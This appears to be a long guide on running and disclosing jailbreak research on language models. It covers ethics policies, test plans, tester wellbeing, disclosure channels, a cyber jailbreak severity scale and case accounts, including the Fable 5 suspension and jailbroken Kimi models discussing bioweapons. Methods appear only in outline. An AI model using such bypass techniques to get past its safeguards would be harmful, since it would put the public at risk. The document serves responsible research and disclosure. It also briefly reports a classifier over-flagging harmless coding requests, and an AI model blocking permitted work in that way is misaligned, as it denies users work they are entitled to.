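The final step is to justify both doing the research and publishing it. Researchers can weigh harms against benefits, ask whether the study violates anyone's rights, or do both. If the two approaches lead to different conclusions, they should explain which they followed and why. Suppose a team could make its test more realistic by using leaked customer conversations. The benefits might outweigh the harms, but the customers never agreed to this use of their conversations. If invented conversations would work nearly as well, the team would struggle to justify using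 the real ones.

The team needs to justify publishing separately from running the study, because it will know more by then. If the jailbreak turned out to work on all three models and one developer had no fix, publishing the details immediately might be wrong even if running the study was right. USENIX says that sometimes the most ethical choice is not to do the research, or not to publish it.

USENIX also tells authors not to start with the decision they want and then look for an argument that supports it. They also can't justify a procedure just by citing an earlier study that used it. The second rule is especially important in jailbreak research because models improve. A prompt that got vague, useless chemistry from a model in 2023 might get practical help from a current one, so the same experiment could now be more dangerous.

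Researchers who discover afterwards that they caused harm should document it and explain what they have done to repair it. USENIX considers it unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway, and then advise others on how to avoid it.

USENIX is more flexible about terms of service. Authors who violate them should at least have assessed the risks and concluded that the violation was appropriate in their circumstances. They may leave some or all of the details out of the paper. Reviewers could therefore accept a jailbreak study that breached a developer's terms, though the researchers would still have breached them.

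One page is too short for everything a team should think through, so it would be sensible to write and date a longer analysis before the first prompt, then summarize it in the appendix later. In *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules*, Huiyun Peng, who co-wrote the stakeholder guide, told Help Net Security that researchers should identify risks early and revisit their decisions with experts when there is significant uncertainty. In a jailbreak study, the obvious time to revisit them is when a model first gives a more dangerous answer than anyone expected.

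### What other conferences ask for

The 2023 code of ethics for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires authors to follow their institution's review process if researchers or a technical system interact directly with human participants. Where no formal process exists, they can arrange an informal review, for instance with peers. This rule would cover a study in which volunteers try to jailbreak a model. It would not cover a study in which scripts send all the prompts and score the answers, although other parts of the code of ethics would still apply.

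ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for computational linguistics conferences, uses a checklist that is especially helpful on data. The 2022 version includes questions about where data came from, what justifies using it, and whether the use is consistent with its intended purpose. It also covers consent from human participants and approval by an ethics board. These questions would matter to a researcher who had copied jailbreak prompts from a private chat group. The members might have shared them for fun, without knowing that she would put them in a dataset under their usernames.

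Cranor and colleagues wrote their non-binding advice to conferences for the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments and laboratories. They recommend that conferences tell authors to avoid harm, document consent, and use an ethics board where one is available and the study qualifies. They also want authors to weigh risks and benefits themselves, whatever a board decides.

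The USENIX policy is the most useful of these for planning a jailbreak study because it deals directly with live services, terms of service and harm to the research team. A researcher can follow its four steps even if she plans to submit to NeurIPS or ACL, or only to write a blog post. She should still check her chosen conference's current rules. Researchers interviewed for *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski et al., 2026) complained that ethics policies differ between security conferences and change from year to year.

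### What reviewers can do about a breach

A reviewer who suspects unethical conduct can flag the paper. According to Hantke and colleagues, at security conferences with a research ethics committee, one or two committee members usually then read the paper, question the authors through the submission system, and make a recommendation. Only the program chairs can reject the paper, and they sometimes publish a paper with a statement about the ethical concerns attached. ACM CCS, another leading security conference, has no central ethics committee and leaves this work to the chairs of its subject tracks.

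Cranor and colleagues recommend a separate ethics review committee because ordinary reviewers may lack the expertise or time. They also advise conferences to have a procedure for reporting and investigating possible violations, including after publication. An investigation could lead to a retraction and, if the policy allows it, a notice to the researcher's employer. Investigations should be quick as well as thorough, because an accusation can delay the work of someone who did nothing wrong.

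Conferences enforce the simpler rules. USENIX may reject a paper without review if its ethics statement is missing or inadequate. Many authors were unprepared when USENIX Security first required ethics sections, for its 2025 conference. Hantke and colleagues report a rejection rate of over 20% in the first cycle, mainly because of missing ethics sections. That figure doesn't measure how many of the studies were unethical.

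Rules about conduct are harder to enforce because reviewers depend on what authors tell them. One interviewee told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that reviewers can't determine whether research was ethical, only whether authors "address the ethics issues in their write-up". A jailbreak paper might not mention that a junior author had asked to stop grading, or that the team kept dangerous answers on a shared drive. Peer review also happens after the testing, too late to prevent harm to the testers.

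Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 and found that 839 did not discuss ethics. Most of those 839 were theoretical or proposed better designs and tools, so many may have had little to discuss. Mandatory ethics sections should reduce the number of papers that omit the topic, but there is little evidence so far that they improve conduct. Several people interviewed by Hantke and colleagues feared that too much regulation would lead authors to have a language model write the section instead of thinking about it. A conference could discourage this by asking for specifics, such as when the team changed its plan because of an ethical concern.

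### Turning the analysis into a test plan

Red-teaming guides offer more practical advice than conference policies on running a test day to day, but they mostly address organizations testing systems they control. Outside researchers also need the developer's permission.

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software flaws, published its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* in 2025. The guide separates tests of the model from tests of the application around it, the infrastructure it runs on, and its behavior in use. This division is useful for defining the scope of a study, because permission to test a model's refusals doesn't necessarily include permission to probe the server.

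The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024) places planning before any attack, including deciding whom to contact if something goes wrong. It treats record keeping during the tests as a separate step. UNESCO and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organizes public tests of AI, wrote *Red Teaming Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2025) for groups whose participants may have no technical background. Organizers of such events should get authorization for the tests themselves, because they can't expect first-time participants to read each company's terms of service.

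A plan for a jailbreak study should cover at least:

- Scope: the limits agreed with the developer, plus the exact model versions and a maximum number of prompts.
- Written authorization: a copy of the permission and the names of the testers it covers.
- Records: each prompt and answer, with the time, model version, settings, account and tester, plus any decision to depart from the plan.
- Stopping rules: what ends a test, who can end it, and who decides whether to resume.

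Records protect the researcher as well as the science. If a developer suspends her account, she can use them to show that she stayed within the agreed topics. The records should include failed attempts and mistakes, since a log of only successes misrepresents how the team behaved.

Stopping rules need the most thought because researchers are least likely to want to stop when a jailbreak starts working. Ethics boards can halt a study after a "serious adverse event", but *The Menlo Report* says it is unclear what counts as one in computing research, so the team should define its own. It could stop if a real person's data appears, if an agent tries to reach a system outside the test, or if an answer is more dangerous than the plan allows. It should also stop if the developer or a tester asks. Any team member should be able to stop a test without the lead researcher's approval, and someone who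 isn't running the test should help decide whether to resume.

The team should stop running trials once it has answered its question. If 100 trials are enough to estimate how often a jailbreak works, another 1,000 would produce a large amount of dangerous text and make the estimate only slightly more precise.

### Limiting harm during testing

Testers should use accounts that belong to the study and that the developer knows about. Testing on a borrowed account could get its owner banned, and testing on a personal account mixes the tester's private conversations with the research records. The team should also avoid using real people's data. A test of whether a model will write a blackmail letter works just as well with an invented victim, and a leak would then not expose a real person.

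USENIX expects researchers who test live services to consider the burden on the provider, including computing time and staff effort, and the effects on other users. They should look for ways to reduce even small risks, for example by running a smaller experiment or using a different method that takes more work. A few hundred prompts to a chat model are unlikely to affect other customers. An AI agent that can send email, buy things or delete files is much riskier, so the team should give it a dummy inbox, a fake shop and copies of files.

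The same applies to websites and other systems that belong to third parties. A team that wants to know whether a jailbroken agent will attack a website should build a test site on an isolated network. Promising to stop the agent before it reaches a real site is a poor safeguard when the agent can act faster than the person watching it.

Dangerous answers need restricted storage from the moment the model produces them. A team can encrypt them, limit access to the people who grade them, and turn off automatic copying to cloud drives and shared notebooks. It should also think before using another company's model as an automatic grader, because that would send the dangerous text to that company, possibly in breach of its terms, and leave a copy outside the team's control.

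It is harder to decide how long to keep the answers. *The Menlo Report* advises researchers who hold risky data about individuals to protect it for as long as it exists and to destroy it after a reasonable period that lets others check the results. The same approach suits dangerous output. The team could keep the date, model version and grade of every trial for years, but delete the most dangerous text once the developer has confirmed the finding and the paper has passed review. The team should agree on the deletion date beforehand and put one person in charge of the deletion. If the developer or a court has asked it to preserve the records, it should get advice before deleting anything.

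Some answers need expert graders. A computer scientist may think a model has given working instructions for a toxin when a biologist would see that a crucial step is wrong. Without the biologist, the team might report a harmless answer as a serious jailbreak or miss a dangerous one. However, an expert's corrections could turn a useless answer into a useful one, so experts should grade answers on an agreed scale and not write down how to fix them. For the same reason, nobody should test dangerous instructions in a laboratory.

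The team can often avoid the most dangerous questions. If it is studying how a safeguard responds to different kinds of prompts, it may be able to use forbidden requests whose answers would do little damage, such as insults aimed at a fictional character. The results might not carry over to biological weapons, where developers often add extra filters, so the paper should state that limitation.

### Care for testers

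USENIX treats harm to the research team as an ethical issue. Authors should explain how they considered their researchers' wellbeing, what they did to reduce the risks, and which risks remained. They should also show that the most junior members of the team could make decisions that were right for them. A doctoral student may not feel able to refuse when her supervisor asks her to grade 2,000 descriptions of abuse. A formal right to refuse is of little use to her if the supervisor also decides whether she gets her degree, so she needs someone else to turn to.

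Security researchers told Sri Ramulu and colleagues about legal trouble and harassment over published results, as well as the psychological strain of studying subjects such as intimate partner violence. Jailbreak researchers could face any of these, especially if their names are on a paper that embarrasses a company or angers an extremist group.

Jailbreak testers often have to imagine what an abuser would want and then ask for it, which goes beyond reading disturbing material. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), argue that this work can cause its own kinds of mental harm, and that red teamers' unmet mental health needs are a workplace safety problem. They compared red teaming with the work of actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators, and looked at how people in those jobs protect themselves. Actors, for instance, may use a routine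 called de-roling to leave a character behind after a performance. A tester might benefit from something similar after posing as a stalker. The comparison can suggest ways to protect red teamers, but it can't show how many of them suffer harm or which measures work best for them.

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had 324 US crowdworkers try to get harmful answers from the company's language models. They warned the workers about the content and encouraged them to choose topics they could tolerate. In a survey, the workers generally said they enjoyed the task and reported few negative emotions.

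These results suggest that red teaming need not be distressing when people can choose what they work on. They are weaker evidence about someone who has to test one horrible subject every day for months. Workers who disliked the task could leave, and a survey about the task would not detect problems that appeared later. The models produced text, so the results may not apply to realistic images or video. Anthropic also had an interest in finding that its workers were well, although that is no reason to dismiss what the workers reported.

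Overall, the evidence supports giving testers as much choice as possible and checking on them throughout the study. Before testing starts, the lead researcher should tell testers about the worst material they are likely to see and let them decline topics without giving a reason. This matters especially for people who have experienced the kind of abuse under study. They may be excellent testers, but nobody should pressure them to take part or to explain why they won't.

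The team can also design the study to reduce exposure. Software can remove obvious refusals so that people read only the answers that need judgment. If automatic grading is reliable, they may need to check only a sample. Testers can take turns on the worst subjects, work in short sessions, and view images first in small black-and-white versions. Paying testers by the hour is better than paying them per successful jailbreak, which gives a distressed tester a reason to continue.

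Support should be in place before anyone needs it. The lead can schedule regular check-ins about how the work is going, budget for counseling, and continue the check-ins for some time after the study ends. A researcher working alone should at least tell someone she trusts what she is doing and ask that person to check on her. She can describe the subject without sharing the material. If she can't arrange any support, she would do better to choose less disturbing test questions.

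## Reporting a jailbreak to those who can act on it

Other people could misuse a working jailbreak, and usually only the developer can fix it. Software security has a well-established way of handling such findings, and jailbreak researchers can borrow much of it. But they still have to settle some questions themselves, such as how many companies to warn and what counts as a fix.

### How coordinated disclosure works for software

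Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it to the software's vendor, and both keep the details secret while the vendor prepares a patch. Security researchers call this period an embargo, and it normally lasts a few months. The finder can publish when it ends even if the vendor has done nothing, so the vendor has a reason to hurry.

Some flaws affect many vendors. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has handled such cases since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that CERT/CC takes the report, works with all the affected vendors on fixes, and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out. It can also assign a CVE number, a public identifier that lets everyone refer to the same flaw.

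### Why jailbreaks fit it poorly

A vendor that receives a report of an ordinary software flaw can usually reproduce it by following the same steps. But a jailbreak that worked for the researcher may fail when the developer tests it, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time and the developer may have changed a filter since the report. The developer could then reject a correct report.

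A jailbreak may also have no equivalent of a software patch. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that a machine-learning model is shaped by data rather than a programmer's logic, so its flaws are often hard to pinpoint but can be easy to exploit. A programmer can fix an ordinary flaw by correcting the line of code behind it, but a developer trying to stop a jailbreak has to retrain the model or adjust a filter without knowing which similar prompts will still work. The change may also block harmless requests.

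One jailbreak may work on several companies' models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". A jailbreak can also work on later models from the same developer. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that a jailbreak already published for DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek could have tested for it before release, so even publishing a jailbreak doesn't guarantee that the developer will fix it.

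Developers of open-weight models can release a safer version, but they can't make anyone switch to it or recall the copies people have already downloaded. Publishing the jailbreak method after that release would still help anyone who kept the old weights.

The NCSC and AISI considered some of these difficulties in their 2025 guidance. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, they want developers to have mature security management and disclosure practices before inviting reports of safeguard bypasses, because developers may otherwise fail to handle the reports properly. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists their other main recommendations. A disclosure program should have a clear scope, and the developer should address known weaknesses before opening it. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for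 example through unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing conversations.

The NCSC and AISI raised two of the hardest questions but left them open: how organizations should work together on attacks that transfer between models, and how anyone can judge severity without knowing where a model is used. The second question matters because the same jailbreak can be much more dangerous in an agent that can run code and reach the internet than in a chat window.

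### What to record and measure

The developer needs to know exactly what the researcher tested. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and drew on consultations with 49 experts. Developers said that a model's name was not enough, because people can use the same model in different modes and through a website, an API or another company's product. Developers also need the version, the access channel and the user's location, which can affect which laws apply. Most of the 12 systems have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box, so a researcher should include these details even if the form has no field for them.

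She should also copy the date, exact time, time zone, settings and account from her test records. Anthropic keeps customer data for Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks, so if she reports promptly and gives exact times, its staff may be able to find the original conversation. She also has to check which model answered. When Anthropic's filters block a request to Fable 5, the user sees a notice and the older Opus 4.8 responds instead. If she overlooks the notice, she could report a jailbreak of the wrong model.

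Next she should report how often the jailbreak works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a jailbreak works one time in five, a developer who tries it three times has only a 49% chance of seeing it work, and might close the report after three refusals. Ten attempts raise the chance to 89%, and 14 raise it above 95%. If the report gives the success rate, the developer knows how many times to try. A jailbreak with a low success rate can still be harmful, because an attacker can also keep trying unless the developer notices the repeated attempts and closes the account.

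To judge how broadly a jailbreak works, the researcher can try it on a few kinds of request within her agreed scope and list where it worked and where it failed. A jailbreak that worked on four of five kinds of request is worth reporting in those terms rather than as universal.

She also needs to find out how much harm the jailbreak adds. The simplest check is to make the same requests without it. If the model still answers them, the safeguards may have a gap, but the jailbreak didn't cause it to answer. She can then compare the answers with what public sources and other models provide. If the subject needs an expert grader, the report should say what the expert concluded or that nobody has checked the answers.

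### Rating severity

Anthropic drafted a jailbreak severity scale after the Fable 5 suspension. Its partners on the scale include Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to Anthropic's Mythos models for defensive cybersecurity. The published early draft, which Mitchell (2026) reported on July 4 in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

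The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores to get an initial level.

| Axis | Low score | High score | What a researcher can report |
|---|---|---|---|
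| Capability gain | The attacker could do the same with existing tools | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | Results of the same task on other public models and tools |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack | Tasks on which it worked and failed |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try | Success rate and the effort involved |
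| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public | Where the idea came from and who else knows |

A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0, regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

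Graders can raise the initial level but never lower it. They might raise it if the developer can't quickly block the jailbreak, or if a narrow jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software. The rule stops a company from lowering the level when the total is embarrassing. But the company still chooses the four scores that make up the total, so it could keep them low from the start.

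Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but want more outside scrutiny because the developer has a stake in the result. They propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. If a company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to sign off, and the decision would appear in published statistics.

The discoverability axis can give a jailbreak reported confidentially a lower rating, and therefore a slower fix, than the same jailbreak posted online. The lower rating makes sense as a measure of present danger, since a jailbreak that one careful person knows is less of a threat than one on social media, but someone else may discover the method independently at any time. A developer should probably use the discoverability score to decide whether it needs to act within hours, and the other three scores to decide whether the jailbreak needs fixing at all.

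No equivalent draft exists for biology, where a grading mistake could do even more harm. A researcher can still organize a biology report around the same four headings, without claiming a CJS level.

### Choosing recipients

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. A researcher who finds a jailbreak may therefore have nowhere to report it, and even if the company has a security address, the people who answer it may not know what to do with the report.

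Anthropic's channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is among the most open. Anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA and may publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Researchers may also report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and it doesn't accept jailbreaks about biological weapons through this channel.

Google relies on the feedback tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or report it as illegal. They received no acknowledgement of the thumbs-down, and neither tool let them describe a jailbreak method. These tools may be enough for reporting a single offensive answer, but someone with a universal jailbreak needs to reach a person.

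If a jailbreak may affect several companies' models, the researcher has to decide whether to warn them all. She can tell the other companies that the method works on one company's model and may work on theirs. She doesn't have to test their models first, and doing so might require separate permission. Anyone who has joined a bounty program should check its confidentiality terms before sending such a warning.

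Reporting a jailbreak to everyone who can act on it takes time. In the FLARE-AI survey, Longpre and colleagues found that reporting forms had from 7 to 53 fields and differed in the information they collected. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

The team released FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool, on July 1, 2026 to reduce that work. It has six required fields and produces one standardized report, which the researcher can download or send to developers, coordinators and incident databases. If a report involves sexual images of children, the tool refers the person to the authorities and doesn't accept the material. At its launch, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. A researcher who uses it should confirm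 that each intended recipient got the report, and send it directly to any that didn't.

FLARE-AI's connections include VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate the disclosure of software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts will review the reports and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. This is probably the best existing option for a jailbreak that affects many models, although CERT/CC can't force a developer to act.

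Developers also share some information with each other under an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum brokered among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But outsiders can't see how much the members use it, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one member can't be sure the others will hear about it.

### Sending the report and agreeing on a delay

A researcher should first make contact without revealing the jailbreak, because many people may read a shared inbox and some support systems automatically copy messages elsewhere. She can give the model, the date, the general subject and the success rate, then ask who is responsible and how to send the evidence securely. Once someone suitable has replied, she can send the full prompts in an encrypted file and give the password through a different channel. She should remove details from dangerous answers unless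 the developer needs them to confirm the finding.

She should also propose a publication date. The 2024 safe harbor proposal suggested usually waiting 90 days, and developers that follow the EU Code of Practice normally can't delay their evaluators' publications for more than 30 business days. The researcher and developer can choose a date in that range and agree on what would justify an extension. A developer that is retraining a model and sending regular updates has a better case for more time than one that has stopped replying.

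The researcher and the developer should also agree on what counts as a fix. A few refusals are weak evidence that a jailbreak has been fixed if it only worked some of the time. If it fails in all of n independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its success rate is roughly 3/n. So 100 refusals are compatible with a success rate of about 3%, and it takes about 300 to rule out a rate above 1%. The developer can run these trials itself and share the results, along with those for simple variations of the original prompt.

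Software maintainers are arguing about whether embargoes still make sense. In May 2026, Bachmeyer argued in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that maintainers should refuse an embargo for flaws found with a language model. He reasoned that someone with the same tool could already have found the flaw and told nobody, so maintainers should work on the patch in public to finish it faster. Another participant in the discussion called it absurd to publicize such findings because doing so would give attackers a greater advantage.

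Bachmeyer's point also applies to jailbreaks, because many people are trying similar methods on the same few models. But openness speeds up a software patch partly because outsiders can help write it and users can install it, whereas only OpenAI can retrain GPT-5.6. The risk of independent discovery is therefore a good reason to keep the delay short, but not to publish a working jailbreak at once.

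If nobody answers, the researcher might send a second message after a week, then try other official channels and individual members of the safety team. If those fail, she can ask CERT/CC for help, or contact a government body such as AISI if the jailbreak could enable serious harm. She should tell the developer when she plans to publish, but never link the date to a demand for money.

Even a very serious finding may get no response. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and attached redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of liability may discourage companies from answering, because a written record that a company knew about a danger could later help someone sue it for negligence. That is plausible, but an overworked safety team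 would also explain the silence. In either case, a researcher who keeps a dated record of her messages can show that she tried to report the problem.

### The Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Fable 5 was released for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to a small group of trusted partners. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and several private organizations spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

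Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly also discussed the issue with US officials, but raised concerns about frontier models in general rather than Anthropic in particular. If this second-hand account is right, Amazon began with ordinary coordinated disclosure, and the government intervened before Anthropic had time to finish a fix.

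At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive. It barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees, from accessing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as an escalation in the US government's use of export controls on frontier AI.

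The government has explained little of its reasoning in public. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The administration described the event as a jailbreak from a highly credible partner, which explains why officials believed the report but not why they considered the jailbreak dangerous enough to justify the ban. Anthropic says the letter cited national security without giving specifics, and that on the day of the directive the company had received only verbal evidence.

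In its statement that evening, Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which it said other public models could find without a bypass. It warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop all new frontier model releases.

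On June 30, Anthropic gave details of its tests on less capable models. Models including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos and had involved only routine defensive work.

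The tests are good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report gave attackers little they didn't already have. They are weaker evidence about the technique, because Fable 5 might have found vulnerabilities that are harder to find if someone had used the same bypass on other software. Anthropic's first statement didn't mention the exploit code. Anthropic lists exploit development among the activities it aims to block on Fable 5, so "routine" seems too mild for that part of the finding, even if a small model could do the same.

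Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive, so its view gives Anthropic some support from within the government. But this is Anthropic's description of CAISI's view, and strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

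During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and that the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also flags more of ordinary programmers' harmless requests during coding and debugging. Users had already complained at launch that Fable 5 was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

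The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after Anthropic disabled it.

The CJS scale might have made the disagreement easier to resolve. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would probably score zero for capability gain and so be rated CJS-0. Officials evidently thought it was far more serious. With a shared scale and the same written evidence, the two sides could at least have worked out whether they disagreed about what the model had done, how widely the technique worked, or how easily attackers could get it.

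Anthropic is now setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, and says it will start deploying preliminary defenses as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. It has also promised to notify the appropriate government officials when someone finds a significant jailbreak, and to let them test the safeguards it builds in response. A researcher who reports to Anthropic should therefore ask whether the company will give the government her name along with her finding. If she contacts the government herself, she should send the developer the same written evidence at the same time.

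### Three reports from outside the large companies

Amazon could expect Anthropic to take its report seriously. Smaller organizations and independent researchers have had mixed results.

Mindgard, a company that tests AI security, found in July 2026 that it could jailbreak two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. Vallance (2026) reported for the BBC, in *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*, that the models then discussed how to make biological weapons and carry out assassinations. Mindgard did not check whether the biological advice would work, so its finding is better evidence that the safeguards failed than that the answers were dangerous.

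*Un AI chinezesc învață pe oricine să facă arme biologice* (Vlădescu, 2026) gives the dates from the BBC's reporting. Mindgard emailed Moonshot on July 27 and again about a week later. On September 12, 47 days after the first email, Mindgard published a blog post. Moonshot contacted Mindgard only after the BBC asked it for comment. It then requested more details and said its models had generally refused such requests at a high rate in internal tests. By September 29, Moonshot had begun an internal review and told the BBC it was discussing the findings with Mindgard.

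Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, defended publishing the jailbreak, saying that Mindgard had informed Moonshot and left out key details of the method. Mindgard waited only about half the usual 90 days, and it sells security testing, so it stood to benefit from the attention. But Moonshot had ignored two emails, and waiting longer would not have protected the public. Before publishing, another researcher in this position could ask CERT/CC to try to contact the developer.

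The timing also shows how little coordinated disclosure can do for open-weight models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights by July 27, the day Mindgard sent its first email. Even if Moonshot had replied immediately, it would have had almost no time to retrain the model before the release. It could still have improved the filters on its own service and warned other companies that planned to host K3.

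The independent jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator usually works in public. In June 2026, he claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards shortly after the model's launch. Anthropic replied that the examples he posted didn't prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. In July, he reportedly claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld the method.

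Withholding a universal jailbreak is much safer for the public than posting it, but a developer can't defend against a method it hasn't seen, and nobody else can verify the researcher's claim to have one. She can send the jailbreak privately to the developer and ask a trusted third party, such as AISI, to confirm that it works. She can then announce the confirmed result without revealing the method. If she announces the jailbreak without having shared it with anyone, other people mainly learn that there is something to look for.

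Rivasseau (2026), a researcher at McGill University, reported one jailbreak method to three companies and described the correspondence in his paper. He sent a report to Anthropic's user safety email address in April 2026 and wrote again on May 20. He says he received no meaningful feedback and could find no other way to report a jailbreak. He then wrote to safety researchers whose addresses he found on Anthropic's papers. One answered, accepted a detailed report, and assured him it would reach the relevant teams.

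OpenAI was more responsive. Rivasseau used its form for reporting content on May 20 and received useful replies within days. He sent a full transcript and an explanation, and OpenAI's support staff told him they had passed the findings to the responsible teams. He also reported the jailbreak to Google twice on May 20 through the feedback tool in Gemini, but heard nothing. He held off publishing his findings at the time to give all three companies a chance to respond.

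| Finder | Developer | First report | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | June 2026 | New classifier by June 30, after the government intervened |
| Barton-Cooper | xAI | October 2025 | Automated reply only |
| Mindgard | Moonshot | July 27, 2026 | Contact after the BBC asked for comment |
| Rivasseau | Anthropic | April 2026 | No meaningful feedback, then a reply from one staff researcher |
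| Rivasseau | OpenAI | May 20, 2026 | Useful replies within days |
| Rivasseau | Google | May 20, 2026 | None |

Most of these accounts come from the people who sent the reports, and there are too few to establish how a company usually behaves. A company may also have fixed a jailbreak without telling the person who reported it. Rivasseau wrote to Anthropic before it opened its cyber channel, but that channel covers only Fable 5 and he had tested older models, so he would probably have needed to find a sympathetic member of staff even if it had been open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have also had to rely on personal contacts to draw attention to their findings, and most researchers don't have such contacts.

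## Deciding what to publish

After reporting a jailbreak and agreeing on a delay, a researcher still has to decide how much of it to make public. She could publish anything from a single success rate to a set of working prompts and the code that generated them. Releasing more lets other people check more of her work, but it also gives more help to anyone who wants to misuse the jailbreak.

### Five levels of release

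| Level | What others can verify | What a misuser gains |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate results | Whether the figures are consistent with each other | Knowledge of which models and subjects are weak |
| General description of the method | Whether the idea is new and plausible, and whether a skilled team can rebuild it | A starting point, which may be enough for a skilled person |
| Redacted examples | Whether the grading looks reasonable in the cases shown | Hints about wording and structure |
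| Artifacts on request to checked researchers | Approved researchers can repeat the study, and others rely on them | Little, unless a recipient leaks the material |
| Full prompts and code | Anyone can repeat the tests, if the model hasn't changed | A working jailbreak that takes no skill to use |

Aggregate results are the safest to publish but the hardest to check. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (2026) tests only open-weight models, reports overall findings and omits successful prompts. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) reports success rates but no specific harmful requests, successful prompts or harmful answers. It also recommends treating prompts and logs as sensitive because they can contain reusable attack strategies.

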